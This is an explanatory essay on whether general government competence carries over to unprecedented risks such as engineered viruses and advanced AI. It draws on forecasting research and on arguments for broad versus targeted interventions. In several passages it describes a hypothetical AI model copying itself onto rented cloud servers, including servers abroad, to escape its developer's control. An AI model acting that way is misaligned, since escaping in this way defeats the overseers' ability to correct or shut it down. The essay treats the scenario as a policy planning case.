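# Whether general institutional competence helps with unprecedented technological risks

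## What the question is and how it can be tested

One question in the study of catastrophic risk and public policy is whether, and how much, general institutional competence helps with unprecedented technological risks. For example, a government that runs its hospitals, collects its taxes and holds its elections well might face a danger that no government has met before, such as an engineered virus or an AI system that its developers cannot switch off. Its officials would know how to hire, budget, consult and enforce rules, but none of them would have handled anything like this.

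Some people who want to prevent catastrophes think general institutional competence helps a good deal with unprecedented technological risks, and they try to make important institutions better at whatever they do. Others think a new danger requires technical knowledge and fast action that good administration does not provide, and they work on one danger at a time. Part of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms.

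### General competence and hazard-specific capacity

General institutional competence is an institution's ability to notice problems, judge them well, and make and carry out decisions, whatever the subject. It consists of state capacity, forecasting and deliberation.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its own policies, through skilled staff, money, information and authority. One example is a tax office that can find nearly every employer in the country and get most of them to pay. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, the political scientists Hanson and Sigman (2021) tie state capacity to a few core functions: protection from external threats, internal order, basic infrastructure and revenue. They divide it into extractive capacity (raising money), coercive capacity (using or threatening force) and administrative capacity (developing policy, delivering services and regulating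 commerce).

Some scholars treat state capacity as a single trait, while others follow the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who wrote of "state capacities" in the plural because a state can be strong in one policy area and weak in another. Hanson and Sigman seek a middle position. They estimate one underlying trait from many indicators, country by country for 1960 to 2015, and report that the three dimensions are closely related. This gives some support to the idea of general competence, but a state whose tax collection and policing improve together could still be helpless against a danger unlike the problems those tasks involve.

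Forecasting, the second strand, is the skill of judging how likely future events are. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a public tournament in 2011 to find out who does this well and how. A team under the psychologist Philip Tetlock won it. Deliberation is the skill of reasoning together towards a judgment or decision. One technique is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A coordinator questions a group of experts over several rounds and lets them revise their answers as the group's view develops.

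In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed three similar abilities that humanity would need: "collective wisdom, technology foresight" and the ability to mobilise a coordinated global response. None of these abilities guarantees good aims, and a very competent ministry may use its competence to build a dangerous technology faster.

Hazard-specific capacity is the knowledge, staff, equipment, plans and legal powers for dealing with one kind of danger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased AI model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. A government would need to know who would detect this, which agency is responsible, whom that agency should consult, and whether anyone has the legal power to get access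 to the cloud provider and order a shutdown. It could have excellent hospitals without having settled any of these questions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives a longer list, which pairs catastrophic AI risks with capacities such as risk modelling, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), control over deployment and independent verification.

Carry-over is the extent to which competence built on familiar problems improves performance on a new one. It can differ from one part of competence to another. A purchasing office that buys hospital equipment quickly can probably buy computer hardware quickly too, but it will not know which tests to run on the hardware.

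General and specific improvements to institutions can overlap. *Improving decision making in key institutions*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, gives the example of corporate governance that lets developers of risky technology cooperate, which improves decision-making and may also be one of the most direct ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Measures of general and specific capacity can overlap too. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of a society's vulnerability to AI risks and its capacity to cope and adapt. These draw on a community's characteristics, resources and policies, some of which would also matter in a flood.

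### What makes a risk unprecedented

An unprecedented technological risk is a danger from a new technology for which there are no comparable past events to learn from. The term comes from *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief by Oxford and Cambridge researchers. The brief's examples are synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial intelligence.

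Unprecedented risks most obviously lack a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. For natural risks, we can estimate a rough one from how long humans have survived. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, reason that humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, which is under 2 percent. So the true risk per century is probably lower than 1 in 500. We can learn very little about the risk of a new technology from ten years without a catastrophe. Even if the technology carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.95^10, or about 60 percent.

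Feedback is scarce for the same reason. Airlines learned a lot of what they know about safety by investigating crashes, but learning this way requires that crashes happen and that people survive to investigate them. For the most extreme risks, there may be no second chance. Beckstead and Ord therefore argue that governments cannot rely on trial and error and have to prepare responses while both the threat and the remedies are still speculative.

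Theory cannot easily fill the gap either, because it is in dispute. Beckstead and Ord compare two pieces of evidence about AI. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers expressed overall scepticism about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. A 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited researchers in the field received 29 replies, and the median respondent gave an 8 percent probability to an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity. Neither exercise settles much, and Mengesha and colleagues describe experts in 2026 as still differing by orders of magnitude over when advanced AI will arrive.

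An analysis also gives less reassurance when it rests on a disputed theory. Bostrom points out that the chance of a hidden flaw in a risk analysis may be much larger than the risk it reports. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but has a one in a thousand chance of being badly wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The possibility of error alone then adds a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, ten times the original estimate.

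The speed of technological change makes all of this harder. The Future of Humanity Institute researchers note that the bombing of Hiroshima came six years after Einstein's first warning letter to President Roosevelt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

However, some risks are only partly unprecedented. COVID-19 came from a new virus in a known family, so it is a useful but imperfect test. There may also be a general skill in handling new dangers. The Future of Humanity Institute brief recommends handling unprecedented technological risks as one class, on the ground that governments can assess them in similar ways and that sensible responses are often similar. It proposes, for example, a contact point where scientists could report safety concerns anonymously.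 Although unrelated to running hospitals, this would help against both an engineered virus and a dangerous AI system.

### Broad and targeted interventions

People who choose where to send money or effort usually meet this question as a choice between broad and targeted attempts to shape the future. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the path civilisation takes over the very long run. He then asked how anyone might influence it. He described a spectrum from very broad attempts, such as better education for talented young people, which rely on ripple effects nobody can foresee in detail, to very targeted ones, such as stopping an asteroid, which aim at a specific effect. He put teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in the middle.

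Two months later, in the talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) distinguished broad from targeted work a little differently. He contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of them. This later version is closer to the present question. On this reading, a broad intervention tries to improve the long-run future by strengthening abilities useful against many possible problems, and a targeted intervention works on one identified problem.

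"Broad" still covers two different properties, which later writers separated. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, distinguishes how many causal paths an intervention works through from how many steps each path has. Promoting peace could reduce the risk of catastrophe through many paths, each with many steps. Handing out bed nets saves lives through one path with few steps: someone distributes the net, someone hangs it up, and it keeps mosquitoes off. Some people therefore use "broad" and "narrow" only for the number of paths, and "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps.

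How broadly an intervention helps and how directly it helps can vary separately. Food reserves are broad and direct, because they would help in many kinds of catastrophe and need few steps to do so. Training one student in the hope that she will someday solve one technical problem is narrow and indirect.

The distinction matters because the probabilities of a project's steps multiply. If a project needs five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of working, the whole chain has about a one-in-three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). With four such chains, all independent, the chance that at least one works is roughly 80 percent. But the chains are often not independent. Better forecasts might help with pandemics, wars and AI, but in every case a minister has to read the forecast and act on it. If there is only a 50 percent chance that ministers will do this at all, the 80 percent chance falls to 40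 percent.

The choice between targeted and broad work can matter a lot to someone with limited money or time. In an invented example, a grant could either reduce one hazard by 1 percent or improve general competence enough to reduce every hazard by 0.1 percent. If twenty hazards contribute equally to the total risk, the targeted grant removes 0.05 percent of the total and the broad grant removes 0.1 percent, twice as much. If one hazard makes up 60 percent of the total, a grant aimed at it removes 0.6 percent, six times as much as the broad grant. These comparisons assume that competence helps as much with unfamiliar hazards as with familiar ones. If it helps much less with unfamiliar ones, the broad grant does least to reduce those. Beckstead wrote in 2013 that nobody knew where the best opportunities lay on the spectrum from targeted to broad work.

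### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Competence helps" can mean at least four things. G stands for an institution's general competence, H for its hazard-specific capacity, and y for how well it copes with the new hazard.

1. General competence is sufficient. If G is high, y will be good enough even when H starts at zero.
2. General competence is necessary. If G is low, y will be poor however large H is.
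3. General competence helps somewhat. With H held fixed, a higher G gives a higher y.
4. General competence is the best use of the next unit of effort. One more dollar or hour spent on G does more good than the same dollar or hour spent on H, or on anything else.

A more modest version of the sufficiency claim is that a competent institution needs no special preparation because it can build H once the danger appears. Whether this is true depends heavily on how much time the institution then has.

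The fourth claim does not follow from the second or third. Suppose an institution's ability to cope is y = G × H, where G is general competence and H is hazard-specific capacity, so that each is useless without some of the other. An institution with G = 8 and H = 1 scores 8. One more unit of general competence raises the score to 9, while one more unit of hazard-specific capacity raises it to 16. General competence is strictly necessary here, but it is the worse investment if both units cost the same, because the institution already has plenty of it. With the two numbers swapped, it would be the better investment. If instead y = G + H, one more unit of either adds the same amount, and only their relative cost matters. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between hazards.

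80,000 Hours gives similar advice. It says that if one problem is much more urgent than the rest and a person can work on it directly, doing so is probably better than working to improve institutions, unless the solutions can't be put into practice until the relevant institution reasons and decides better.

### What each kind of study can show

Any test has to measure competence before the new danger arrives, or at least separately from the outcome. Otherwise an observer will call a government competent because it coped, and the claim becomes true by definition. Hanson and Sigman similarly warn about judging a state by its effects on society, because a state that chose not to use its power can look the same as one that had none. This will matter a good deal with AI, where a government may do nothing either because it can't regulate or because it chose not to.

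Argument can show which claims follow from which, and what would have to be true for improving institutions in general to be more effective than working on specific risks, but not how much general competence helps with unprecedented technological risks.

Experiments are much better at showing cause and effect. A researcher can train a randomly chosen half of a group of forecasters and compare their accuracy with that of the other half. But the questions need clear answers within a reasonable time, and questions about unprecedented catastrophes don't have them. Even if forecasts improve, an institution's decisions may not. 80,000 Hours concedes that we do not know much about the extent to which better forecasts improve decisions in large organisations. An experiment can therefore support the third claim only for one strand of competence, on the kind of task it used.

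Researchers can compare how whole governments handled real emergencies across countries, but without random assignment. Capable states tend to be richer and to have older populations and better death records, and any of these differences can distort comparisons of death tolls. A correlation across countries therefore provides some evidence on whether competence helps somewhat, but much less on whether it is sufficient or necessary.

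One well-documented case of a highly competent institution failing against a new danger is enough to refute the claim that competence is strictly sufficient, and one case of a weak institution succeeding is enough to refute the claim that it is strictly necessary. Case histories can also show the mechanism, such as who knew what, and when. But they are a biased sample, because historians write more about famous failures and rescues than about cases in which somebody competent quietly prevented the problem.

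These methods can test the fourth claim only if they also measure cost. If a study finds a benefit from better deliberation but doesn't report what the improvement cost or what the same money would have bought elsewhere, it gives the donor little help in deciding what to fund.

Governments' record on AI concerns the kind of danger in question, but the worst outcomes people fear have not happened, so nobody can score governments on how well they prevented or survived them. Observers can still check whether governments that are good at other things have hired specialists, run tests, passed laws and noticed incidents. Mengesha and colleagues offer a more systematic approach. They take a list of things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and ask, for each scenario, whether the government could do each one in time without special preparation. This comes close to directly measuring whether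 general competence carries over to AI. Their pilot covers 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and they leave auditing actual governments' capabilities to future work.

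## The arguments for and against carry-over

Supporters of general competence argue that since we can't tell which danger is coming, it makes sense to build abilities that would help with any of them. Sceptics answer that we know enough about some dangers to prepare for them directly, and that a well-run institution loses much of its advantage when it faces a new kind of problem.

### Planning for a problem nobody can name

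In 2013 and 2014 three writers defended broad work by imagining a well-meaning person in the past. In his thesis, Beckstead described someone in 1500 who reads a novel about something like a telephone and decides to help future people communicate quickly over long distances. This person knows almost nothing about how such a device might work, so any designs he drafted would be useless. Beckstead thought the person would do better to become a teacher or to fight political and religious threats to science. People born later could then invent the telephone.

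Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, imagined an altruist in 1800 who lacked most of modern economics, physics, biology and probability theory. He would almost certainly have chosen the wrong specific cause, but he might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that help people cooperate would still matter centuries later. Tomasik doubted that people today could do much better at naming a specific cause more than a few decades ahead. He compared the attempt to Socrates trying to work out whether the Higgs boson exists, when the most Socrates could have done was encourage other people to think.

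In *Optimal existential risk reduction investment*, Gwern Branwen (2014) imagines an Englishman in 1500 who decides that preventing the end of humanity is the most important task, and so spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. His research is worthless unless it persuades people to drop the subject. If he had worked, invested or made scientific discoveries instead, he would have added a little to the growth that later paid for vaccines and space programmes.

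All these stories rest on the premise that we cannot name the future problem, or at least not describe it well enough to do useful work on it. This premise is older than the stories, and the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on broad and narrow interventions traces it to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who asked in 1973 whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb.

The three writers disagree about what to do instead. Branwen recommends economic growth and science. Tomasik leaves technology and growth off his list of things that are good in most futures because he is unsure whether faster technology does more good than harm. He wants more cooperation and better institutions. So even if the premise is true, it supports broad work in general, and whether better institutions are the best kind of broad work remains open.

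The telephone story also depends on three conditions that Beckstead spelled out: future people must want telephones, they must be vastly better than we are at making them, and there must be no very effective way to work on telephones now. He was using the story for an unusual purpose, to argue that anyone hoping for an infinitely good outcome should mostly just help humanity survive and flourish.

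With AI, only the condition about wanting clearly holds, since nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe. Most of the people who would have to manage a crisis in 2030 are already working today, and by then they will have a few more years of knowledge. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can do effective work on the problem now. The telephone also had no deadline, since people could have kept writing letters for another 50 years. A government that takes 50 years too long to learn how to control a dangerous technology may be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

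### Ord's replies

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord responded to the historical stories. According to the EA Forum entry, he argued that comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead because most existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the 20th century. Someone in 1500 had no such technology to work on, while someone today can work on engineered viruses or AI. Ord also argued that because broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work, people should favour targeted work even if they differ somewhat about the merits of each.

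In Robert Wiblin's 2017 interview, *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, Beckstead said he too had increasingly come to favour targeted work. He had half expected better-informed people to have an argument he hadn't heard for why AI mattered less than it seemed, but none ever gave him one. He also said that broad goals such as economic growth already have plenty of supporters, including everyone who wants their own company to succeed. But he thought broad work was still the better choice for someone who sees the future as all "unknown unknowns" and believes we can't plan more than five or ten years ahead for technologies that don't yet exist.

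Ord's point about named technologies greatly weakens the examples from 1500 and 1800. It is less effective against a modest version of the same worry, because naming a technology isn't enough for useful work on it. We can say that AI is dangerous without knowing whether the danger will come from criminals using it to attack power grids, a small group using it to seize power, or a system escaping its developers' control. Preparations for one of these may be useless against the others.

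Suppose that dangers we can name make up a share s of the total risk, and that a targeted grant has a chance q of preparing for the right form of the danger. If it does, it removes a fraction a of that share, so on average it removes s × q × a of the total risk. In 1500, s was close to zero, so targeted work could have removed almost none of the risk, however well people did it. If s is 0.8 today and q is 1, the grant removes 0.8a. If q is only 0.25, it removes 0.2a, and a broad grant of the same size does better if it reduces total risk by more than that.

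The chance q should be higher for dangers that are close. Tomasik doubted guesses made more than a few decades ahead, and he granted that anyone who guessed a specific area with decent precision could have a lot of influence. His argument therefore has little bearing on a danger that experts expect within ten years, though it still applies to whatever comes after AI.

The point about money is powerful if returns diminish in the usual way, with each doubling of a field's funding producing about the same amount of progress. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the money already there. If broad work has 10,000 times as much funding as targeted work, the next dollar does equal good in both only if doubling the funding for broad work is worth 10,000 times as much as doubling it for targeted work. Few people who prefer broad work would claim so large a difference.

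However, the ratio depends on what we count as broad. It's enormous if we include every school, court and university, but no donor is choosing whether to fund all of those. A donor who pays for better forecasts in one ministry is joining a small field, which may be about as neglected as many targeted ones. The ratio has also probably fallen since 2020, because several governments have set up specialist AI bodies. Ord's figure is a good reason not to fund economic growth in general, but a weaker one against funding an obscure improvement in how governments make decisions.

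### Knowledge, speed and technical judgment

A sceptic about carry-over can argue that general competence might do little against an unprecedented danger if it did not bring the right knowledge, speed and technical judgment. This objection would apply even if general competence cost nothing.

Much of an experienced agency's competence is knowledge of its own subject. A food regulator knows from decades of records which factories cause outbreaks, which tests catch contamination and which companies' explanations to distrust. Most of this knowledge would be useless for assessing an AI model. The regulator's staff would not know which specialists to hire, what to inspect or what the rules should require. If a test found no dangerous ability in the model, they could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers had failed to bring it out.

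A competent agency can hire experts in a technology it doesn't understand, and this works well when the experts agree. When they disagree by orders of magnitude, as they do over when advanced AI will arrive, officials have to decide which experts to trust, which takes some of the knowledge they were trying to hire. General competence still helps, because officials can keep records of who turned out to be right, pay rival experts to criticise each other, and notice when an adviser has money at stake. They can do all this without understanding the technology, although it takes time and works better when predictions are soon proved right or wrong.

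Good administration is also often slow on purpose. Before a ministry issues a rule, it consults the people affected, has lawyers check the text and estimates the costs. These steps prevent mistakes and corruption in ordinary times, but in an emergency that lasts a few days, an official who follows them all correctly will finish too late. Emergency services practise acting fast, and some of that practice should carry over to any emergency. The difficulty is greatest for regulators and legislatures, whose reputation for competence often rests on being careful.

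Technical judgment is the ability to choose the right measure when nobody has established what it is. In the previous section's scenario, an AI model has copied itself onto rented computers. Officials might notice within the hour, agree on a plan by the evening and persuade every cloud provider in the country to cooperate, then shut down all the copies they have found on the assumption that there are none abroad. If that assumption is wrong, their speed and coordination will have achieved very little, because the copies abroad will still be running.

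Officials usually acquire this judgment by making many mistakes and discovering them, and no one has seen dozens of AI models escape. A general habit of doubting one's own plans would have helped the officials in the example, and people can learn that habit from ordinary work. But with that habit alone, the officials would have realized only that the plan might fail. They would have needed specialists to know that they should look for copies abroad, and how.

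### How the stages of a response combine

An illustrative model with invented numbers makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that an institution facing a new danger must notice it, decide to act, carry out the decision and be technically right about what to do. Its chance of success is then the product of its chances of getting through each stage, given success at the earlier ones. In the model, general competence determines the chances of noticing, deciding and acting, and hazard-specific capacity determines the chance of being technically right.

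A fairly well-run institution might have a 0.6 chance at each of the three general stages and only a 0.2 chance of being technically right. Its chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.043. The table shows what happens if reformers raise the general stages to 0.8, if specialists raise technical correctness to 0.6, or if both do. The last column instead averages the four numbers, so that strength at one stage makes up for weakness at another.

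| Improvement | All four stages needed | Stages can substitute for each other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.043 | 0.50 |
| Noticing, deciding and acting raised to 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Technical correctness raised to 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.75 |

When the institution needs all four stages, the improvements help much more in combination. Better technical judgment adds about 0.09 to the chance of success in the original institution and about 0.20 in the reformed one. Specialists and reformers therefore both have a reason to want an institution with general competence and technical expertise.

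Technical correctness is the weakest stage in this example, so a one-point gain there (from 0.20 to 0.21) adds three times as much as a one-point gain in noticing alone. But a general reform improves noticing, deciding and acting together. Near the starting numbers, raising each of those three by one point adds almost exactly as much as raising technical correctness by one point, so the better investment is whichever costs less.

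Either kind of improvement alone would still leave failure likely. If technical correctness stayed at 0.2, an institution that noticed, decided and acted perfectly would still fail four times out of five. Perfect technical judgment would raise the chance of success to only 0.22 if the general stages each stayed at 0.6.

The model leaves out any effect of general competence on technical judgment. If the reformed institution is also better at finding and trusting the right experts, and this raises its technical correctness from 0.2 to 0.4, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.20, twice what the table gives for general reform. Optimists about carry-over could accept the rest of the model and disagree with sceptics only about how much general reform raises technical correctness.

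If the stages are substitutes, as in the last column, the gains add up, and general reform beats technical work in this example. Stages can sometimes substitute for each other in practice. Cities used quarantine against plague centuries before anyone knew what caused the disease, because separating people works fairly well whatever the germ is. A government might shut down every large data centre for a week without knowing which one was running the dangerous system. This would be extremely expensive and would work only if the government had enough authority and the danger was still confined to those buildings.

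Repeated attempts can also make up for poor judgment. Suppose the institution can try three different technical measures, each with an independent 0.2 chance of being right, and can tell when one has worked. Its chance of finding a measure that works rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49, and its overall chance of success rises from 0.043 to about 0.11, a slightly larger gain than it would get from the general reform in the table. Disaster researchers debate a similar choice between anticipating dangers and building the resilience to recover from them. General competence should therefore carry over best to dangers that develop slowly enough for a government to correct its mistakes.

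### Whether reform can arrive in time

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has called better institutions a good goal that could help, but has given two reasons for not focusing on them. The first is that AI may become dangerous before general reform has had time to work. The second is that it is very hard to find changes that would improve all decision-making. Because circumstances change, nobody can predict well what a given reform, such as a new voting system, will do in the long run.

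He would rather start by identifying specific measures that would reduce the biggest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would make the world better able to assess and adopt those measures. This approach led to his interest in safety standards for AI.

Karnofsky's doubt about predictability is a problem for the thought experiments. Tomasik favours broad work because the future is hard to foresee, but that also makes it hard to know whether a voting reform will do any good in 30 years. Broad work avoids this problem only if some improvements are good in nearly any circumstances. Peace may be one of them, but a particular change to the civil service is a much less obvious candidate.

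Supporters reply that reform is still worth trying, in case AI takes longer than expected or reform goes faster. Some want radical experiments, such as charter cities (new cities with their own laws) or governments that rely on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. They hope successful experiments will spread.

The longer a reform takes, the more likely the crisis is to arrive before it is ready. Suppose the crisis has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. A 15-year reform would then have about a 21 percent chance (0.9^15) of being ready in time, compared with about 73 percent for a three-year project.

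With these figures in the stage model, general reform that takes 15 years and does nothing until it is finished raises the chance of success from 0.043 to about 0.055. Technical work that takes three years raises it to about 0.106, a gain five times as large. Before we considered timing, the technical gain was only about one and a half times as large. But many reforms start to help before they are complete, and a reform that arrives too late for one crisis may be ready for another if people survive the first.

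Uncertainty about when AI will become dangerous makes slow reform look better than the average forecast suggests. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, the organization's co-founder Benjamin Todd described scenarios ranging from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, since a new graduate and a senior official can have influence at different times.

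Suppose the yearly chance of a crisis is equally likely to be 30, 10 or 2 percent. Averaged across the three cases, a 15-year reform has about a 32 percent chance of being ready before the crisis. Using the average yearly chance of 14 percent instead would give only about 10 percent. More than three quarters of the 32 percent comes from the case where the yearly chance is 2 percent, which is the one supporters of reform have in mind. The calculation supports some slow reform, mainly by people who are badly placed to do anything faster.

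A newer reply is that reform may take less than 15 years. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article by Qureshi that 80,000 Hours published in September 2025, argues that AI could improve institutions quickly. Some of the tools she describes, such as automated fact checkers and forecasting systems, would help people work out what is true or likely to happen. Others would help groups cooperate. Negotiation software could search a huge number of possible agreements for one that suits everybody, and verification systems could check whether the parties are keeping it.

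The research organisation Forethought makes a related case in *Design Sketches*. Decision-makers often know less than they could because learning takes effort and attention, and AI could reduce how much of each they need. If tools like these achieved the general reform in the stage model within three years, the chance of success would rise to about 0.086 instead of 0.055. The tools might also arrive soonest in the scenarios that look worst for ordinary reform, because rapid AI progress would speed up both the tools and the danger.

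Researchers can measure how accurately AI systems forecast, but an accurate forecast helps only if an official uses it. Qureshi's example of delay is the technology behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which researchers had proved by the mid-2000s but which reached the public as vaccines only in late 2020. She uses it to argue that people could shorten such delays, but it also shows that something can work for about 15 years before institutions put it to use.

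If a government uses AI to assess the dangers of AI, the tool may share a fault with the system it is assessing, such as a tendency to underrate certain dangers. Officials would then need independent technical staff to check the tool, so the government would still need expertise in the specific hazard.

Companies may build the tools anyway, since accurate forecasts are worth a lot to financial traders. Qureshi grants that this reduces the value of working on them, but replies that a few months could matter, and that there is much less profit in predicting things traders don't care about or in helping people reason about ethics. Only a handful of projects were building such tools when she wrote, and she thought it would be good to have a few hundred people working on them. 80,000 Hours does not recommend the work as widely as it recommends more established fields. That seems about right, since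 the main benefit would be speed and the effect on real governments is still mostly a guess.

### Harmful aims and faster danger

Under the stage model, an institution succeeds when it is technically right and does what it has decided to do. But an institution may be very good at doing something harmful. For example, a government can use the same forecasting system to prevent a war or to choose the best moment to start one.

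Qureshi replies that truly malicious people are uncommon. She thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, failing to foresee the consequences or failing to find an agreement that would have suited everyone better, and that better tools would help with all of these. She may well be right about how often malice occurs, but with catastrophic risks the size of the harm can matter more. If 19 well-meaning users of a tool each do one unit of good with it and a malicious twentieth does 30 units of harm, the tool does more harm than good. Qureshi accepts that better tools could, in an extreme case, help someone seize power, so she wants many people and institutions to have them.

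Cooperation has a similar problem. She cites an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin on the difference between everybody cooperating and some people cooperating. Everyone may be better off if all companies agree on safety rules, but not if three of them learn to collude against the rest.

Competent institutions can also do harm without malice or mistakes, because they serve some people and not others. In a talk on extinction risk, the Australian Treasury (2026) explains that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on reducing it because much of the benefit goes to future generations and people in other countries. A government that became better at serving its current voters would still have this problem. It might even build risky technology more effectively, because its citizens would get most of the profits while the whole world shared the danger.

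Tomasik saw something like this as the biggest danger in leaving problems to later generations. He expected future people to be intelligent but worried that they might not care about the same things, so he asked for "more wisdom", not just more intelligence. The objection from aims is a reason to be selective about which institutions to improve, or to change whom they answer to. For example, giving better forecasts to an agency that inspects dangerous laboratories is safer than giving them to everyone.

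Even an institution with good aims may speed up the danger. In an interview, Wiblin suggested to Beckstead that tools that make people more productive also help those who cause harm, deliberately or not, and that unintentionally harmful activity might even be the majority. A government with excellent universities and quick planning permission will get AI research and data centres sooner, as well as AI safety research.

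In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether it would be good to enhance human intelligence. Smarter people would probably speed up work on machine intelligence, work on how to control it, and most other research. He imagined a device that accelerates everything by the same factor, which would change nothing but the timing of events. The effect of an improvement therefore depends on whether it speeds up some things more than others.

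In the interview, Beckstead distinguished risks that build up for as long as we remain in some condition from risks that come with a particular transition. Once countries have enough nuclear weapons for a devastating war, for example, every year brings some chance of one, so it is better to pass through that period quickly. Transition risks arise when society reaches a certain point. How well we cope with them depends on how prepared we are by then, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

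Reaching safety sooner can lower some risks while raising others by about as much, as an invented example shows. Suppose we face a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year until we reach safety, plus a 5 percent risk from the arrival of powerful AI along the way. If reaching safety takes 50 years, we have about an 86 percent chance of surviving both. If it takes 25 years, the yearly risks add up to about 5 percent instead of 10. But if having less preparation raises the risk from AI from 5 percent to just under 10, our overall chance of survival is no better than before.

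Beckstead leaned towards favouring faster progress. He thought that growing societies tend to be more peaceful and more willing to compromise, and that powerful AI would remove many other risks if people managed it well. He was less sure about favouring faster progress if AI might arrive within a couple of decades, because society would be less prepared.

Economic models have not settled the matter. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), societies at first accept more risk of extinction to grow faster, then spend more on safety as they become richer, so the risk rises and then falls. The philosopher David Thorstad objects, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, that the model assumes consumption drives the risk, but new technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. He also objects that the model assumes more work on safety will be enough to bring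 them down.

The model's timescale also fits AI poorly. In the online discussion of *Existential risk and economic growth*, a reader pointed out that faster growth appears to increase the risk of extinction over the model's first 100 years. Most people who worry about AI are thinking of the next few decades, which fall within that period.

Bostrom saw a reason to expect intelligence to favour safety. Engineers can improve machines partly by trial and error, but they may have to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligent system before they build one. Greater intelligence should especially help with the foresight this requires. The same argument applies to only some institutional abilities. Better forecasting and more open criticism of plans should help people see dangers in advance, but faster procurement and cheaper electricity help whoever is building the most, which at present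 is usually the AI companies. Qureshi makes a similar distinction among AI tools. She thinks fact checkers are much safer to build than systems that excel at strategic planning or persuasion, because work on such systems could directly improve the abilities that make AI dangerous.

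## What forecasting tournaments show

Forecasting is the part of general competence that researchers can measure most easily, because a forecast about an election or a ceasefire soon turns out right or wrong. If the skill carries over to unprecedented technology, people who predict elections and wars well should also predict AI capabilities well. Tournaments held since 2011 partly test this.

### The Good Judgment Project

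From 2011 to 2015, five university groups competed in IARPA's forecasting tournament by assigning probabilities to world events. Philip Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won in all four years. It ran experiments during the tournament, so we know some of the reasons it won.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could change their forecasts until a question closed. The researchers gave some volunteers, chosen at random, about 45 minutes of training. The most effective version taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates, extrapolate trends and watch for errors such as overconfidence.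 The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams.

The tournaments measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and the result, counted as 1 if that outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. Anyone who always says 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

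After the first year, the researchers put the most accurate 2 percent of forecasters, 60 people, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. People now use the word for anyone with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts across many subjects. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
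|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Untrained, in teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

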